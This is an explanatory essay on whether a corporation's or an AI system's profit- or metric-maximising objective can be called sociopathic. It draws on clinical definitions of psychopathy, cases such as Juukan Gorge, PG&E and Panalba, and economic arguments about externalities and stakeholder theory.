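# Whether a company's or an AI system's objective can be called sociopathic

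## What is being called sociopathic

For at least two decades, critics of business have described companies as psychopathic or sociopathic, and some people now use the same words for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They mean, roughly, that a company or system pursues one measured goal, such as profit or clicks, and disregards the harm it does to others. Both words come from psychiatry and criminology, where they describe people. Philosophers and business scholars disagree about whether the words can apply to anything else and, if so, what they would mean.

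*Are Corporations Like Psychopaths?* (Schwenkenbecher, 2024) uses the mining company Rio Tinto's destruction of two rock shelters to test the comparison between corporations and psychopaths that the legal scholar Joel Bakan made famous in the book and film *The Corporation*. Rio Tinto blasted the shelters, at Juukan Gorge in the north of Western Australia, on 24 May 2020 to expand an iron ore mine. People had occupied them continuously for 46,000 years. The traditional owners of the land, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura People (PKKP), hold the gorge sacred, and a survey commissioned by Rio Tinto had placed the shelters among the most significant archaeological sites in the country. The company had legal permission for the blast. After a public outcry it apologised without reservation, and its chief executive and several other senior executives stood down. The PKKP told a parliamentary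 inquiry that they had found the company disrespectful, uncaring and even cruel.

Someone who calls the destruction at Juukan Gorge the work of a psychopath might be stating a fact about Rio Tinto, condemning it, or comparing it to a certain kind of person. The speaker could just as easily be talking about the pursuit of profit, or about the executives who stepped down.

Much of the argument is about the company's or system's goal, which economists and engineers call an objective function. This is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which a decision-maker then tries to make as large as possible. A mining company would be using one if it ranked every plan for a site by expected profit and carried out the top plan. Real companies are messier than this, but critics complain that some of them come close. A metric is a measured quantity, such as profit or clicks, that people use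 to score performance. The minutes that users spend on Facebook are a metric, and they were central to the testimony that prompted *Is Facebook a psychopath?* (Brodsky, 2021). The data scientist Frances Haugen had testified that Facebook knew its platform held people's attention by exploiting negative emotions, and that it refused changes that would hurt its profits. The harm she described comes from trying to maximise a metric, not from measuring it.

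An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and is not included in its price. A steelmaker that buys ore from the mine at Juukan Gorge pays for the digging and shipping, but not for what the PKKP lost.

Legal personhood gives an organisation rights and duties in its own name, so that it can own property, make contracts, sue and stand trial. In June 2020 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, pleaded guilty as a legal person to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, after its equipment started the Camp Fire, a wildfire. According to Fortune's *PG&E dodges 90 years in jail for fire* (2020), the judge said that a human defendant would probably have received ninety years. Nobody can imprison a company, and the law capped the fine at $10,000 a death, so with fees and costs PG&E paid about $4 million. The premise of Bakan's film, as The Canadian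 Encyclopedia's *The Corporation* summarises it, is that whoever has the legal rights of a person should face judgement as one. That premise is weaker than it looks, because courts treat companies as persons so that people can enforce contracts against them and collect damages, and this doesn't imply that a company has a personality that could be disordered.

### The clinical words

The modern idea of psychopathy goes back to Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941. Cleckley's patients were charming, seemed intelligent, and showed no nervousness or delusions. They also lied easily, felt little for anyone, and kept wrecking their own lives for no evident gain. Cleckley did not consider violence essential to the condition. In a passage that appears in Londnr's *Diary 2*, he compared one such man, who had a sharp mind but could not take in the emotional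 side of human existence, to someone who is colour-blind.

Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist who had worked in British Columbia's prisons, turned the description into a checklist. He first circulated it in 1980 and published the current version, the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), in 1991. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files and scores each of 20 items 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies in part and 2 if it fits well, so totals range from 0 to 40. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30 in the United States and 25 in the United Kingdom. The average in North American prison samples is about 22, and roughly one prisoner in five reaches 30. Later statistical studies found no natural gap between psychopaths and everyone else, so psychopathy is a matter of degree and the threshold is a convention.

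Eight of the twenty items on Hare's instrument concern how a person feels about others and treats them: glib charm, a grandiose sense of self-worth, pathological lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness, and failure to accept responsibility. Most of the other twelve describe a disorderly or criminal life, including impulsivity, lack of realistic long-term goals, juvenile delinquency, and many short marriages. People who call a company a psychopath are nearly always thinking of the first eight. But someone who received full marks on those eight and zero on the rest would score 16, far below either threshold, so being cold and deceitful is not enough to count as a psychopath on this instrument.

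The popular image of the psychopath as a perfectly rational and ruthless calculator is therefore a poor guide to clinical psychopathy. Schwenkenbecher reviews research finding that psychopaths are imprudent, bad at carrying out long-term plans and slow to correct behaviour that damages their own interests. The neuroscientists Arielle Baskin-Sommers and Inti Brazil trace this to a bottleneck in attention. On a simple task with a single goal, psychopaths ignore distractions better than other people do, which can look like cold efficiency. They do worse when a task has several parts to keep track of, as most dealings with other people do. A company that plans a mine decades ahead is much more like the popular image than like Hare's prisoners.

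Psychopathy has never been an official diagnosis in the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The first edition, in 1952, had a category of "sociopathic personality disturbance". Since 1980 the manual has listed antisocial personality disorder, which is defined mainly by conduct. To qualify, an adult must show at least three of seven features, including repeated lawbreaking, deceit, impulsivity and lack of remorse, and must have shown signs of conduct disorder before the age of 15. The manual's editors preferred behavioural criteria because they doubted that clinicians could agree on whether a patient feels guilt. As a result, the diagnosis covers two to three times as many prisoners as the PCL-R does. In the current edition psychopathy appears only as an optional specifier, in a section on alternative ways of classifying personality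 disorders. The World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* long had a parallel diagnosis, dissocial personality disorder. Its newest edition replaced that with a general rating of severity, to which a clinician can add "dissociality" as a trait.

Sociopathy is a looser term. The American psychologist George Partridge promoted it around 1930 for people whose trouble showed in their relations with society. After the DSM dropped it, it became an everyday word for callous antisocial character. Some writers use it only when upbringing has produced that character. In *Snakes in Suits* (2006), written with the organisational psychologist Paul Babiak, Hare uses "sociopathy" for the outlook of people who grew up in an antisocial or criminal subculture and absorbed its norms. Unlike psychopaths, who Hare says lack the capacity for guilt and loyalty, these people may have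 an ordinary capacity for both, but they direct it by their own group's standards.

Critics who call a company sociopathic usually mean that it has no conscience at all, which Hare would call psychopathic. Hare's sense of "sociopathic" might suit a different complaint, that decent employees have learned from those around them to regard certain harms as normal.

Psychologists also dispute how much of psychopathy the checklist captures. Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke argued that their colleagues had come to mistake the PCL-R for a complete description of the condition, that it omits central features such as low anxiety, and that it relies too much on criminal behaviour, which risks overdiagnosis. Hare replied that they had misrepresented his work and taken his words out of context, and he threatened to sue for defamation. A journal accepted their paper in 2007 but did not print it until 2010,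 according to Scientific American's *Fear Review*. The dispute affects how to interpret lawful conduct by companies, such as the blast at Juukan Gorge. If criminality is central to psychopathy, such conduct is weak evidence of it, however callous. If Skeem and Cooke are right that personality is central, the lawfulness matters much less, and the judgment depends on whether a company has a personality to assess.

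### The target of the charge

A critic who uses the word "sociopathic" may be describing the objective, the organisation or system that pursues it, the people inside, or those who designed it. Critics switch between these, often within a sentence. The remedy a critic proposes usually shows which one they mean more clearly than the insult does, and people have proposed remedies of every kind for PG&E.

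Truthdig's *PG&E Put Profits Over Wildfire Safety, Judge Says* reports that William Alsup, the federal judge who supervised PG&E's probation for an earlier gas explosion, accused the company of enriching its shareholders when it should have been clearing trees that could fall on its power lines. If the accusation is about the company's objective, it would apply to any utility that ranked its plans by return to investors. Replacing the managers would not address it, but a change of ownership might. Newspaper editors quoted by Common Dreams (2022) asked whether the state or a nonprofit should run the company, a remedy that makes sense if the fault lies in the company's purpose.

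The criminal court convicted and fined PG&E for a crime that killed 84 people, and the company agreed to report to an outside monitor. The court convicted no executive because, as the district attorney explained to Courthouse News, California holds executives criminally liable for a corporation's crime only if they personally knew of it. The business ethicist Chris MacDonald, in a comment under Business Ethics Blog's *The Corporation is Not a Psychopath* (2011), similarly says that BP was responsible for its oil spill even if no individual inside the company was. Whether an organisation can be an agent in its own right is a difficult philosophical question.

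In a brief to Alsup, Catherine Sandoval, a law professor and former state utilities commissioner, accused PG&E of "cognitive immaturity". She argued that the corporation needed the training a convicted individual would have received in prison, but proposed counselling for its executives. That may be good policy, since a company can't attend a course itself, but as a diagnosis it assumes that the company's fault lies in how its executives think.

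Some research looks for the fault in individuals, and uses "corporate psychopath" to mean a person who works for a company. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) assessed 203 corporate professionals for psychopathic traits and compared the results with their performance ratings. These people were not a random sample, because their companies had picked them for management development programmes. The estimate usually drawn from Babiak and Hare's work, and repeated in Third Bit's *The Corporation as Psychopath*, is that three or four managers in a hundred meet the clinical threshold, compared with about one in a hundred of the general population. Even if the figure is four in a hundred, it is hard to explain the conduct of whole companies by their psychopathic managers unless those few hold most of the power.

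A diagnosis of one member may reveal little about an organisation. Dockrill (2026), in *The World's First Corporate Psychopath May Have Just Been Identified*, describes a study by Clive Boddy, a researcher in organisational behaviour, of Jeronimus Cornelisz, a merchant of the Dutch East India Company. After the company's ship *Batavia* ran aground off Australia in 1629, Cornelisz took charge of the survivors and is thought to have organised the murder of about a hundred of them. Boddy finds in Cornelisz all ten traits on a list derived from Cleckley. The diagnosis deserves some caution, because Boddy made it from archives four centuries later and used his own list. But even if the diagnosis is right, it is not evidence that the company's objective was psychopathic, because Cornelisz was working against that objective by planning, before the wreck, to steal the company's treasure.

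A company can also behave sociopathically without any of its managers being sociopaths. At Olympus, a Japanese maker of cameras and medical equipment, managers hid $1.7 billion in losses for nearly twenty years, under several chief executives. Third Bit concludes that "No individual needed to be a psychopath", because each new layer of management found the deception easier to continue than to stop. This explanation is plausible, but it is one reading of one scandal, and successive executives did choose to keep lying.

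The last candidates are the designers. For a company, these are its founders and the legislators who set the terms on which it operates. The inquiry into Juukan Gorge, for example, found severe flaws in the heritage law that had made the blast legal. For an AI system, the designers are the people who decide what it should maximise. An AI system has no staff, so the charge must fall on the objective, the system or the designers. A designer may be careless or callous, or may have chosen a poor metric in good faith, but only callousness is close to what the clinical words describe.

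### What would make the charge true

A speaker who says "this firm is ruthless" can mean it as a literal diagnosis, a moral judgement of the firm's character or a comparison, and different facts would make each claim true.

As a diagnosis, "sociopathic" attributes a psychological condition to the firm, the lack of a capacity for pity that a healthy subject of its kind would have. For that to be true, the firm must be the kind of thing that has such capacities. Lacking remorse is not enough, since a filing cabinet also lacks it and is not ill. There would also have to be a valid way of examining the firm, and Hare regards the checklist as valid only when a qualified clinician applies it to a person under controlled conditions. Finally, the symptoms must all belong to the same firm. MacDonald objects that Bakan's film collects them from dozens of different companies, a method by which universities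 and charities would also count as sociopathic.

A judgement of character depends less on psychological evidence and more on past conduct. A character trait is a stable disposition to notice, value and respond to certain reasons. On this reading, a ruthless firm is one that reliably gives other people's suffering too little weight. One bad decision would not establish that; the evidence would have to come from the firm's behaviour over years and under different managers, including occasions when decency would have cost it little. Michael Deems, the judge who sentenced PG&E, spoke of "callous disregard for the citizens of Butte county". "Callous" is also a word on Hare's checklist, but Deems was assessing guilt. PG&E was already on probation for an earlier disaster, which is relevant to guilt in a way that a brain scan would not be. This reading still requires that a firm can have a character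 and answer for it.

A company can be called ruthless as a comparison, without implying that it has a mind or a character. The comparison is true if the company's conduct resembles a ruthless person's in the respects that matter to the speaker, just as "the sea was cruel that winter" can be a fair remark about the number of drownings. *Corporation as psychopath* (Brueckner, 2013) similarly explains the parallel as a "moral projection" that legal personhood invites. How apt such a comparison is depends on whether it leads people to expect the right things. People who expect a profit-seeking company to ignore costs that it does not have to pay will often be right, but they will often be wrong if they also expect it to be reckless with its own money, as Hare's prisoners are with theirs.

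In practice, people start by comparing a company to a sociopath and end up diagnosing it as one without noticing. Part of the reason may be that people judge a corporation's intentions and values with the same mental processes they use on one another, according to research by the psychologist Susan Fiske cited in Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Machiavelli Inc*. The resulting impression isn't evidence that the company is sociopathic, because people would form it whether or not the company had intentions.

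Not every sense of "sociopathic" can apply to every target. A clinician could in principle diagnose an executive or an engineer, and anyone may judge their character. An objective function is only a rule for ranking outcomes. It has no feelings or dispositions of its own, so any judgement of character must be about whoever adopts it. A critic who calls profit maximisation itself sociopathic can therefore mean, at most, that an agent who followed only that rule would act like a person without a conscience. Whether that is true depends on what the rule takes into account.

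## How an objective function can be indifferent to harm

Suppose a factory can run any one of three processes. Each earns the owners a profit and does some harm to the neighbours, both measured in thousands of dollars a day.

| Process | Profit | Harm to neighbours | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A manager who ranks the processes by profit alone will run A. The ranking would be the same if A did ten times as much harm or none, and that is all indifference requires. The manager need not dislike the neighbours or even think about them.

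A manager who subtracts harm from profit will choose B, giving up 1 in profit to spare the neighbours 17 in harm. The manager still accepts some harm, preferring B to the harmless C because C would cost the owners another 5 and spare the neighbours only 3 more. Using a common unit also requires somebody to make the difficult judgement of how many dollars a case of asthma is worth, and a low enough figure would make A the best choice again.

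### Indifference and malice

A malicious manager counts harm to the neighbours as a gain in itself. If only A, B and C are available, malicious and indifferent managers both run A, so the choice does not show which kind is in charge. Suppose an engineer then invents process D, which earns 11 and harms nobody. The indifferent manager switches to D because it earns more, and the neighbours benefit by accident. A malicious manager who adds harm to profit scores A at 30 and D at 11, and stays with A.

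All these managers maximize profit minus *w* times harm, where *w* is the weight the manager gives to harm. The weight is zero for an indifferent manager, positive for a concerned one and negative for a malicious one. Malice can be too weak to affect a manager's choice. A manager who values each unit of harm at a fiftieth of a unit of profit would also switch to D, because D earns 1 more than A and A's harm is worth only 0.4 to this manager.

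Critics who call a company sociopathic are usually accusing it of indifference. Rio Tinto presumably would have left the rock shelters at Juukan Gorge alone if the ore had been somewhere else, although the gorge's traditional owners called the company cruel, which may suggest something worse than indifference.

An indifferent manager responds to penalties. Suppose that only A, B and C are available and the government charges a fine of *f* dollars for each dollar of harm. A now earns 10 − 20*f*, B earns 9 − 3*f* and C still earns 4. The manager switches from A to B once *f* exceeds 1/17, or about six cents for each dollar of harm, and from B to C once *f* exceeds 5/3.

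Such a small fine works because B is nearly as profitable as A. If B earned only 5, the fine would have to exceed 5/17. It would also have to be larger if inspectors caught only one offence in ten, because a manager who cares about average profit would treat a fine of *f* as *f*/10. That manager might also find it cheaper to hide the smoke than to reduce it. The legal cap on PG&E's criminal fine made *f* very low, though the company also faced civil claims from the victims. A malicious manager is harder to deter than an indifferent one, because a manager who values each unit of harm at *m* will switch from A to B only when *f* exceeds *m* + 1/17.

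A manager who is indifferent to harm but fined for causing it makes the same choices as an unfined manager who gives harm a weight equal to the fine. A company's good behaviour under regulation is therefore poor evidence that it cares about anyone. Its behaviour when it faces no penalty for harm is better evidence.

### When profit is a safe guide

Many people who defend profit as a company's goal think that, under the right conditions, companies do the most good for everyone by pursuing their own financial success. The American economist Michael Jensen gave an influential version of this argument in *Value Maximisation, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). He drew on two centuries of economics to argue that social welfare is greatest when every firm maximises its total market value, provided that there are no externalities or monopolies and every good has a price.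 Total market value includes the firm's debt and other financial claims as well as its shares, so a manager cannot raise it merely by shifting losses from shareholders to lenders.

The argument depends heavily on those conditions. When everything has a price, a firm pays for whatever it uses up, including other people's clean air. If the neighbours owned the air around the factory and charged 1 for each unit of harm, the profits from A, B and C would be −10, 6 and 4. A manager who cared only about profit would then run B, just as a considerate manager would.

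Monopoly breaks the link between profit and welfare in another way. Suppose a company is the only maker of a medicine that costs 2 a dose. One patient would pay 10 for a dose and another would pay 5. If the company has to set one price, it can charge 5 and sell two doses for a profit of 6, or charge 10 and sell one dose for a profit of 8. With no competitor to force the price down, it charges 10, and the second patient goes without a medicine that was worth more to them than it cost to make. Together, the company and the patients gain 8 at the higher price and would have gained 11 at the lower.

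Even where the conditions hold, "social welfare" in arguments of this kind usually means a total based on what people are willing to pay. This total gives more weight to a rich person's wish than to a poor person's equally strong need.

When Jensen's conditions hold, an indifferent firm behaves the same way as one that gives full weight to others' losses, so the charge of sociopathy is strongest when they fail. Juukan Gorge is a clear case, because what the traditional owners lost had no market price.

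Economists disagree about how often the conditions fail in practice. The Kent Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked finance economists whether running companies to maximise shareholder value creates significant negative externalities for workers and communities. Several replied that it depends on regulation. Gregor Matvos of Northwestern University wrote that a profit-maximising company will pollute if environmental regulation is poor but not if it is effective. Thomas Philippon of New York University wrote that maximising shareholder value is not socially optimal unless taxes and subsidies perfectly cancel every externality, including market power. Amir Sufi of the University of Chicago accepted that there are examples of such harm but thought it hard to argue that they are the rule. These positions are compatible, because firms that ignore unpriced harm may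 do very little of it in most industries and a great deal in a few.

### Friedman and the stakeholder reply

The best-known defence of profit is an essay that the economist Milton Friedman published in the *New York Times Magazine* in 1970. It mainly argues that executives are employees of a company's owners and should run the business as the owners wish. Friedman wrote that this will generally mean making "as much money as possible" while keeping to the basic rules of society, both in law and in "ethical custom" (quoted in Hart and Zingales, 2017, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*). On this view, executives who give the company's money to good causes are spending other people's money.

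Critics often leave out the conditions Friedman attached to the pursuit of profit. Elrick and Thies (2018), in *The Social Responsibility of Business*, searched university websites and found the essay's headline, that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, more than ten times as often as the conditions, which include open competition "without deception or fraud". Elrick and Thies are right that Friedman did not defend profit at any price. But his conditions may not stop the factory from running A. If the smoke is legal and the factory competes openly and honestly, the only remaining obstacle is ethical custom, and Friedman did not explain what that requires. An executive following his advice could therefore run A unless the town had a strong custom against poisoning one's neighbours, in which case the executive would have to run B or C.

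The business scholar R. Edward Freeman set out stakeholder theory in a 1984 book. Under this theory, managers should serve the interests of all the groups a company depends on, called its stakeholders, which include employees, customers, suppliers and local communities as well as shareholders. John Mackey, a founder of the grocery chain Whole Foods Market, defended a version of the theory in a 2005 exchange with Friedman. Mackey granted that investors see profit as the purpose of a business, but argued that customers, employees and other stakeholders have their own, equally legitimate purposes.

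Friedman replied that his differences with Mackey were "for the most part rhetorical", because Whole Foods' spending on its stakeholders also served its profits. Elrick and Thies conclude from this that Friedman endorsed stakeholder theory, which seems too strong. Friedman and Mackey agreed about how to run Whole Foods, where treating people well was profitable, but they would have had to disagree about a company where it wasn't profitable. Elrick and Thies also cite a review of 21 studies of social responsibility and financial performance, in which twelve studies found a positive relation and only one found a negative one. Conflicts between profit and decency may therefore be rarer than critics suppose. But profitable companies may have more to spend on being responsible, and a positive relation across companies doesn't rule out harm to the neighbours of a factory for which process A is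 the most profitable.

Friedman could also answer that in such cases the company should make its money and the owners should use their share to repair the damage if they care about it. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, which owners can give to as easily as companies can. They reject it where the same activity produces both the profit and the damage and nobody can cheaply undo the damage afterwards. If the factory ran A instead of B, its owners would have an extra 1 to spend, which is unlikely to be enough to repair 17 of harm. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of a kind used in mass killings. A shareholder who worries about such killings would probably achieve less by donating the profits to gun control than the company would by not selling the magazines.

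The model also shows how a company can disregard harm that its owners care about. A shareholder who feels responsible for a decision gives the damage it does a weight between 0 and 1, and will vote for the cleaner process if the profit lost is smaller than that weight times the damage avoided. Moving the factory from A to B reduces profit by 1 and damage by 17, so every shareholder with a weight above 1/17 would vote for B. The threshold is the same as for the fine because a shareholder's concern and a fine enter the calculation in the same way.

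Hart and Zingales assume, however, that the same shareholders feel no responsibility for a decision in which they had no say, and will pay full price for shares in a company that runs A. They assume this because many people with social concerns hold shares in tobacco and gun companies. If the assumption is right, the share price does not reflect the owners' moral concerns, and a manager who maximises it will run A even if every owner would have voted for B. The company's disregard for harm then comes from its objective rather than from a lack of empathy among its owners. Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders should vote on company policy, which would make them feel responsible for it.

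### Whether a company can have more than one aim

Jensen argued that stakeholder theory fails logically because it is impossible to maximise in more than one dimension, so purposeful behaviour requires an objective with a single value. Stakeholder theorists tell managers to serve everyone but refuse to specify how to trade one group's interests against another's. Jensen made the same complaint about the Balanced Scorecard, a management tool that can rate a business on two dozen measures without combining them into an overall score. Managers who have no score to answer for can do what they like, and Jensen suspected that this was part of the theory's appeal to them.

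This argument is partly right, as the factory example shows. Process A gives the highest profit and process C the least harm, so a manager told to maximise profit and minimise harm cannot follow the instruction. But this is no reason to choose profit over other single-valued objectives, such as profit minus *w* times harm, where the company chooses the weight *w*. Managers have to decide how much weight to give harm, and that weight need not be zero.

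The company also does not need to settle on an exact weight. B is the best process for any weight between 1/17 and 5/3, so two directors could give the neighbours weights that differ by a factor of 28 and still both choose B. If the options were closer together, small differences in the weight would change the decision.

A constraint is another way to combine two aims. The company could choose the most profitable process that does no more than 5 of harm, which would rule out A and select B. With a limit of zero, it would select C. Friedman's position has this form, with law and custom setting the limits. A constraint suits harms that a company should refuse to do however profitable they are, because a weighted sum allows any harm if the profit is large enough. If A earned 30, its profit minus harm would be 10, and a manager who gave the neighbours' losses full weight would still run it. But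 a constraint leaves the manager indifferent to harm within the limit. Under a limit of 5, the manager would replace B with a process that earned 9.1 and did 5 of harm, adding 2 to the neighbours' losses for a gain of 0.1.

Jensen's worry about accountability still stands after these replies. If the company never states its weight, a manager can defend A by claiming a weight of 0.05, or C by claiming a weight of 2, and nobody can show that either choice was a failure. Some of the economists who answered the Kent Clark Center shared this worry. David Hirshleifer of the University of Southern California wrote that a target of serving many stakeholders lets managers pursue their own preferences, and Lars Hansen of the University of Chicago wrote that "balance" is not a workable instruction until someone resolves the trade-offs. These are good reasons to fix the weights or limits in advance and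 publish them. They are weaker reasons to set the weight at zero, because managers who are accountable to investors for profit would still be accountable to nobody for the smoke.

A standard argument for giving shareholders priority is that workers and lenders have fixed claims on the company, such as wages and interest, while shareholders receive whatever is left. Once the others have received their due, the argument goes, maximising the remainder harms no one. Licht, in *The Maximands of Corporate Governance*, objects that the other claims are neither fixed nor well defined. When a company is in trouble, its workers, creditors and shareholders can disagree in good faith about what each is owed, and managers have to reconcile them to keep the business going. The objection applies even more clearly to the neighbours, who have no contract with the factory. Licht still accepts maximising shareholder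 wealth as a second-best rule for American managers, largely because nobody since the 1930s has worked out how to implement the alternatives.

Jensen proposed a compromise called enlightened value maximisation. Under it, managers should pay close attention to stakeholders, because a firm that ignores them cannot maximise its value, and should settle conflicts between them by choosing what most increases the firm's long-run value. This would improve the conduct of many companies. A manager who looks ten years ahead will take account of lawsuits, boycotts and new regulations that a manager who looks one quarter ahead would miss, which has the same effect as a higher fine. But the objective still gives harm itself zero weight, so neighbours who are too poor to sue and too few to organise a boycott would count for no more than under the ordinary rule.

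### The Panalba experiment

If disregard for harm can come from the objective, then changing a board's objective should change how ordinary people on it behave. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School tested this in a role-playing experiment from 1972 to 1977. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, he reports that almost 2,000 people from ten countries took part, in 319 groups. Most were management students, and 55 of the groups came from executive training programmes.

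Each group played the board of Upjohn, an American drug company, at an emergency meeting in August 1969. The case was based on real events. Upjohn sold an antibiotic called Panalba, which brought in about $18 million a year, or 12% of its American income. Scientists estimated that the drug was causing 14 to 22 deaths a year that were unnecessary, since rival companies sold safer substitutes that were equally effective and cost about the same. An expert panel had unanimously recommended a ban, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was planning to impose one. The board had 45 minutes to choose among five courses, which ranged from recalling the drug immediately to continuing to sell it while fighting the ban by legal and political means.

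Armstrong estimated what each course would cost. Recalling Panalba would cost stockholders $20 million, employees $2 million and customers nothing. Fighting the ban would cost stockholders $4 million and employees $0.2 million, but it would cost customers $33.8 million in uncompensated deaths and illnesses. As in the factory's choice between A and C, the course that was best for the owners was the worst overall.

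The control groups received no statement of the board's purpose. In a second version, participants read that the board had resolved in 1950 to represent the stockholders and maximise profits, and they saw only the estimates of stockholders' losses. In a third version, they read that the board had resolved in 1950 to consider all its stakeholders, and they also saw estimates of the losses to customers and employees. In a fourth version, participants saw the same estimates as in the third, and representatives of employees, customers, suppliers and the local community held four of the seven board seats.

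| What the board was for | Groups | Fought the ban | Took a middle course | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Stockholders only | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| All stakeholders | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| All stakeholders, with representatives | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

The share of boards that fought the ban fell from about three-quarters to less than a quarter when they were given a wider stated purpose and the figures to go with it. This drop is hard to attribute to the participants' characters, because they came from the same kinds of courses in every version and few of them approved of the harmful decision when they considered it from outside. Armstrong described Upjohn's conduct to 71 students, managers and academics. Of these, 97% called it irresponsible, and 2% said that as chairman they would have done the same. Before the role-play, 76% of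 the participants whom Armstrong asked said that as managers they would serve all stakeholders.

Nobody had told the control groups to maximise profit, yet they fought the ban as often as the groups that had read the stockholder resolution. Armstrong attributes this to people bringing the stockholder role with them when they join a board. The script may also have pushed them towards that role. In the control version, one member had been president when Upjohn launched Panalba, others owned large amounts of stock, and the current president brought suggestions from a lawyer for delaying the FDA and from a lobbyist for overruling it.

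The experiment does not isolate the effect of the aim, because the stakeholder groups received new information along with their new purpose. Armstrong tried to separate the two. Control groups that saw the losses to customers and employees without any statement of purpose behaved no better and perhaps slightly worse. Changing the purpose without providing the figures did not prove effective either. The factory formula may explain why. Harm affects the score only through *w* times harm, so a board needs both a weight and an estimate. All the groups knew about the deaths, but only some had both a figure for them that they could compare with the stockholders' losses and a reason to make the comparison.

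The new aim also had less effect than it would have had if the boards had taken it literally. Recalling the drug had the smallest total cost, $22 million against $38 million for fighting the ban, but only 12% of the boards with the stakeholder resolution chose it. Most chose a compromise, such as stopping production and selling the remaining stock.

The experiment also had limits common to its kind. Armstrong used whatever classes were available, invented the loss figures to make the case extreme, and studied people who knew that no patient would die. Still, the real Upjohn did what most of the control groups did. It obtained an injunction against the FDA and applied political pressure before withdrawing Panalba from the American market in March 1970. Armstrong and Green (2012) reviewed the experimental evidence in *Effects of corporate social responsibility and irresponsibility policies*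 and concluded that codes of ethics requiring fair treatment of stakeholders reduce irresponsible decisions when backed by management and by accounts that cover stakeholders. They opposed laws that would force companies to be socially responsible.

Directors' personal values also influence how they weigh harm. Armstrong found no significant differences by nationality or age, but did not measure anyone's values. *Shareholderism* (Adams, Licht and Sagiv, 2009) surveyed the values of directors and chief executives of Swedish public companies and presented them with dilemmas based on famous court cases. Those who cared most about power, achievement and independence were more inclined to side with shareholders, and those who cared most about the welfare of others were less so, even after accounting for age, gender and role on the board. Directors appointed to represent employees were more sympathetic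 to other stakeholders, although in most cases even they sided with the shareholders. A company that states a narrow aim may also attract directors who already agree with it.

### Whether a formula can be callous

A callous person notices suffering, or easily could, and is unmoved by it, but the rule "rank the processes by profit" cannot notice anything. A considerate person may also use the rule. An official, perhaps out of concern for the neighbours, may want to set the fine at the right level. To do that, the official has to predict what a profit-maximising manager will do, and so ranks A, B and C by profit exactly as the manager does. If the rule were callous in itself, it would also be callous when the official used it.

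A law can't notice suffering either, but people call a law cruel when enforcing it causes suffering or when it reveals the cruelty of the legislators who passed it. Calling an objective callous makes sense in the same two ways. It can mean that people who act on the objective will do harm, which is true of profit when A is available and false when D is. It can also be a judgement of whoever adopted the objective, which depends on what they knew. An owner who tells managers to maximise profit in a town where the factory pays for its smoke may care a great deal about the neighbours. An owner who gives the same order knowing that nobody will pay for the smoke, and that A is the most profitable process, is much easier to call callous. An owner who never asked about the smoke may only be negligent.

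People who follow an objective that others have set are harder to judge. Many of Armstrong's participants seemed troubled by what they had decided. Some misread the evidence in a way that made the drug look safer, and others argued that they were only following their role. In an experiment reported in *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility* (Rose, 2007), experienced company directors recognised the ethical and social implications of their decisions but sometimes set them aside because they believed that the law required them to maximise shareholder value. Many legal scholars dispute that belief. Rose expected more ethics teaching to have little effect on many such people. Unlike a callous person, they already notice the harm and regret it, but they act in the same way.

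These directors have a conscience that the objective can override. An agent that always acted on the profit ranking and had no other dispositions would be exactly as indifferent as the formula. Calling it callous as well would require showing that it could have recognised the neighbours' suffering as a reason to stop.

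## The case for and against diagnosing the corporation

Gregory Daneke proposed a theory of the sociopathic firm in a management journal almost twenty years before the film *The Corporation* was released. *Regulation and the Sociopathic Firm* (1985) combined abnormal psychology with evolutionary economics to explain why some modern firms fail to become socialised. Children learn from the people around them which harms others won't tolerate, and a firm might learn the same from its workers, customers and neighbours. Daneke suggested that government regulation may not help firms learn this, and may even make their sociopathic behaviour worse.

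Daneke offered this only as a preliminary observation, but regulation does sometimes create an opportunity for a ruthless firm. American pharmacies used to make a progesterone injection, prescribed to prevent premature births, for about $20 a dose. In 2011 the FDA approved a branded version, Makena, and KV Pharmaceutical, which had the exclusive right to sell it for seven years, announced a price of $1,500. On the blog Studies in Emergent Order, the political theorist Gus diZerega wrote that only a sociopath would raise the price so much. A reader replied that a sociopath could not have charged even $25 if the law had let everyone else keep selling the drug for $20. The monopoly did create the opportunity, but Daneke's theory would also require it to have made KV care less about patients, and it need not have done so. KV also responded to regulators as an indifferent firm would, cutting the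 price by more than half soon after the FDA said it would not act against pharmacies that kept making the cheap version.

The sociopathic firm Daneke describes could presumably learn to behave better. In Joel Bakan's account, the fault is harder to correct because the law builds it into every large company.

### Bakan's argument

Bakan wrote *The Corporation: The Pathological Pursuit of Profit and Power* (2004) while working on the film, and confined its argument to large, publicly traded companies of the British and American kind. The argument has four steps:

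1. The law treats a corporation as a person.
2. The law obliges the people who run it to put its shareholders' interests above everyone else's.
3. A person run in this way treats everyone else only as a means.
4. A person who treats others only as means is a psychopath.

Bakan thinks that most people who run companies are good people, so the conclusion is about the institution and not its staff.

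### What legal personhood contributes

Bakan writes that by the end of the nineteenth century, courts had turned the corporation into a person with an identity separate from its owners and managers. Shareholders had become too numerous and scattered to hold a firm's rights and duties themselves, so someone else had to hold them under the law.

American law also treats partnerships, trusts and estates as persons, under a definition from the United States Code that Stibbe (2013) quotes in *The Corporation as Person and Psychopath*. Bakan (2024), in *Corporate Capitalism's Moral Lack*, points out that universities, towns and charities can be corporations too. Legal personhood alone is therefore no more reason to suspect a business corporation of psychopathy than to suspect an estate or a charity. The argument depends on what the law requires business corporations to do.

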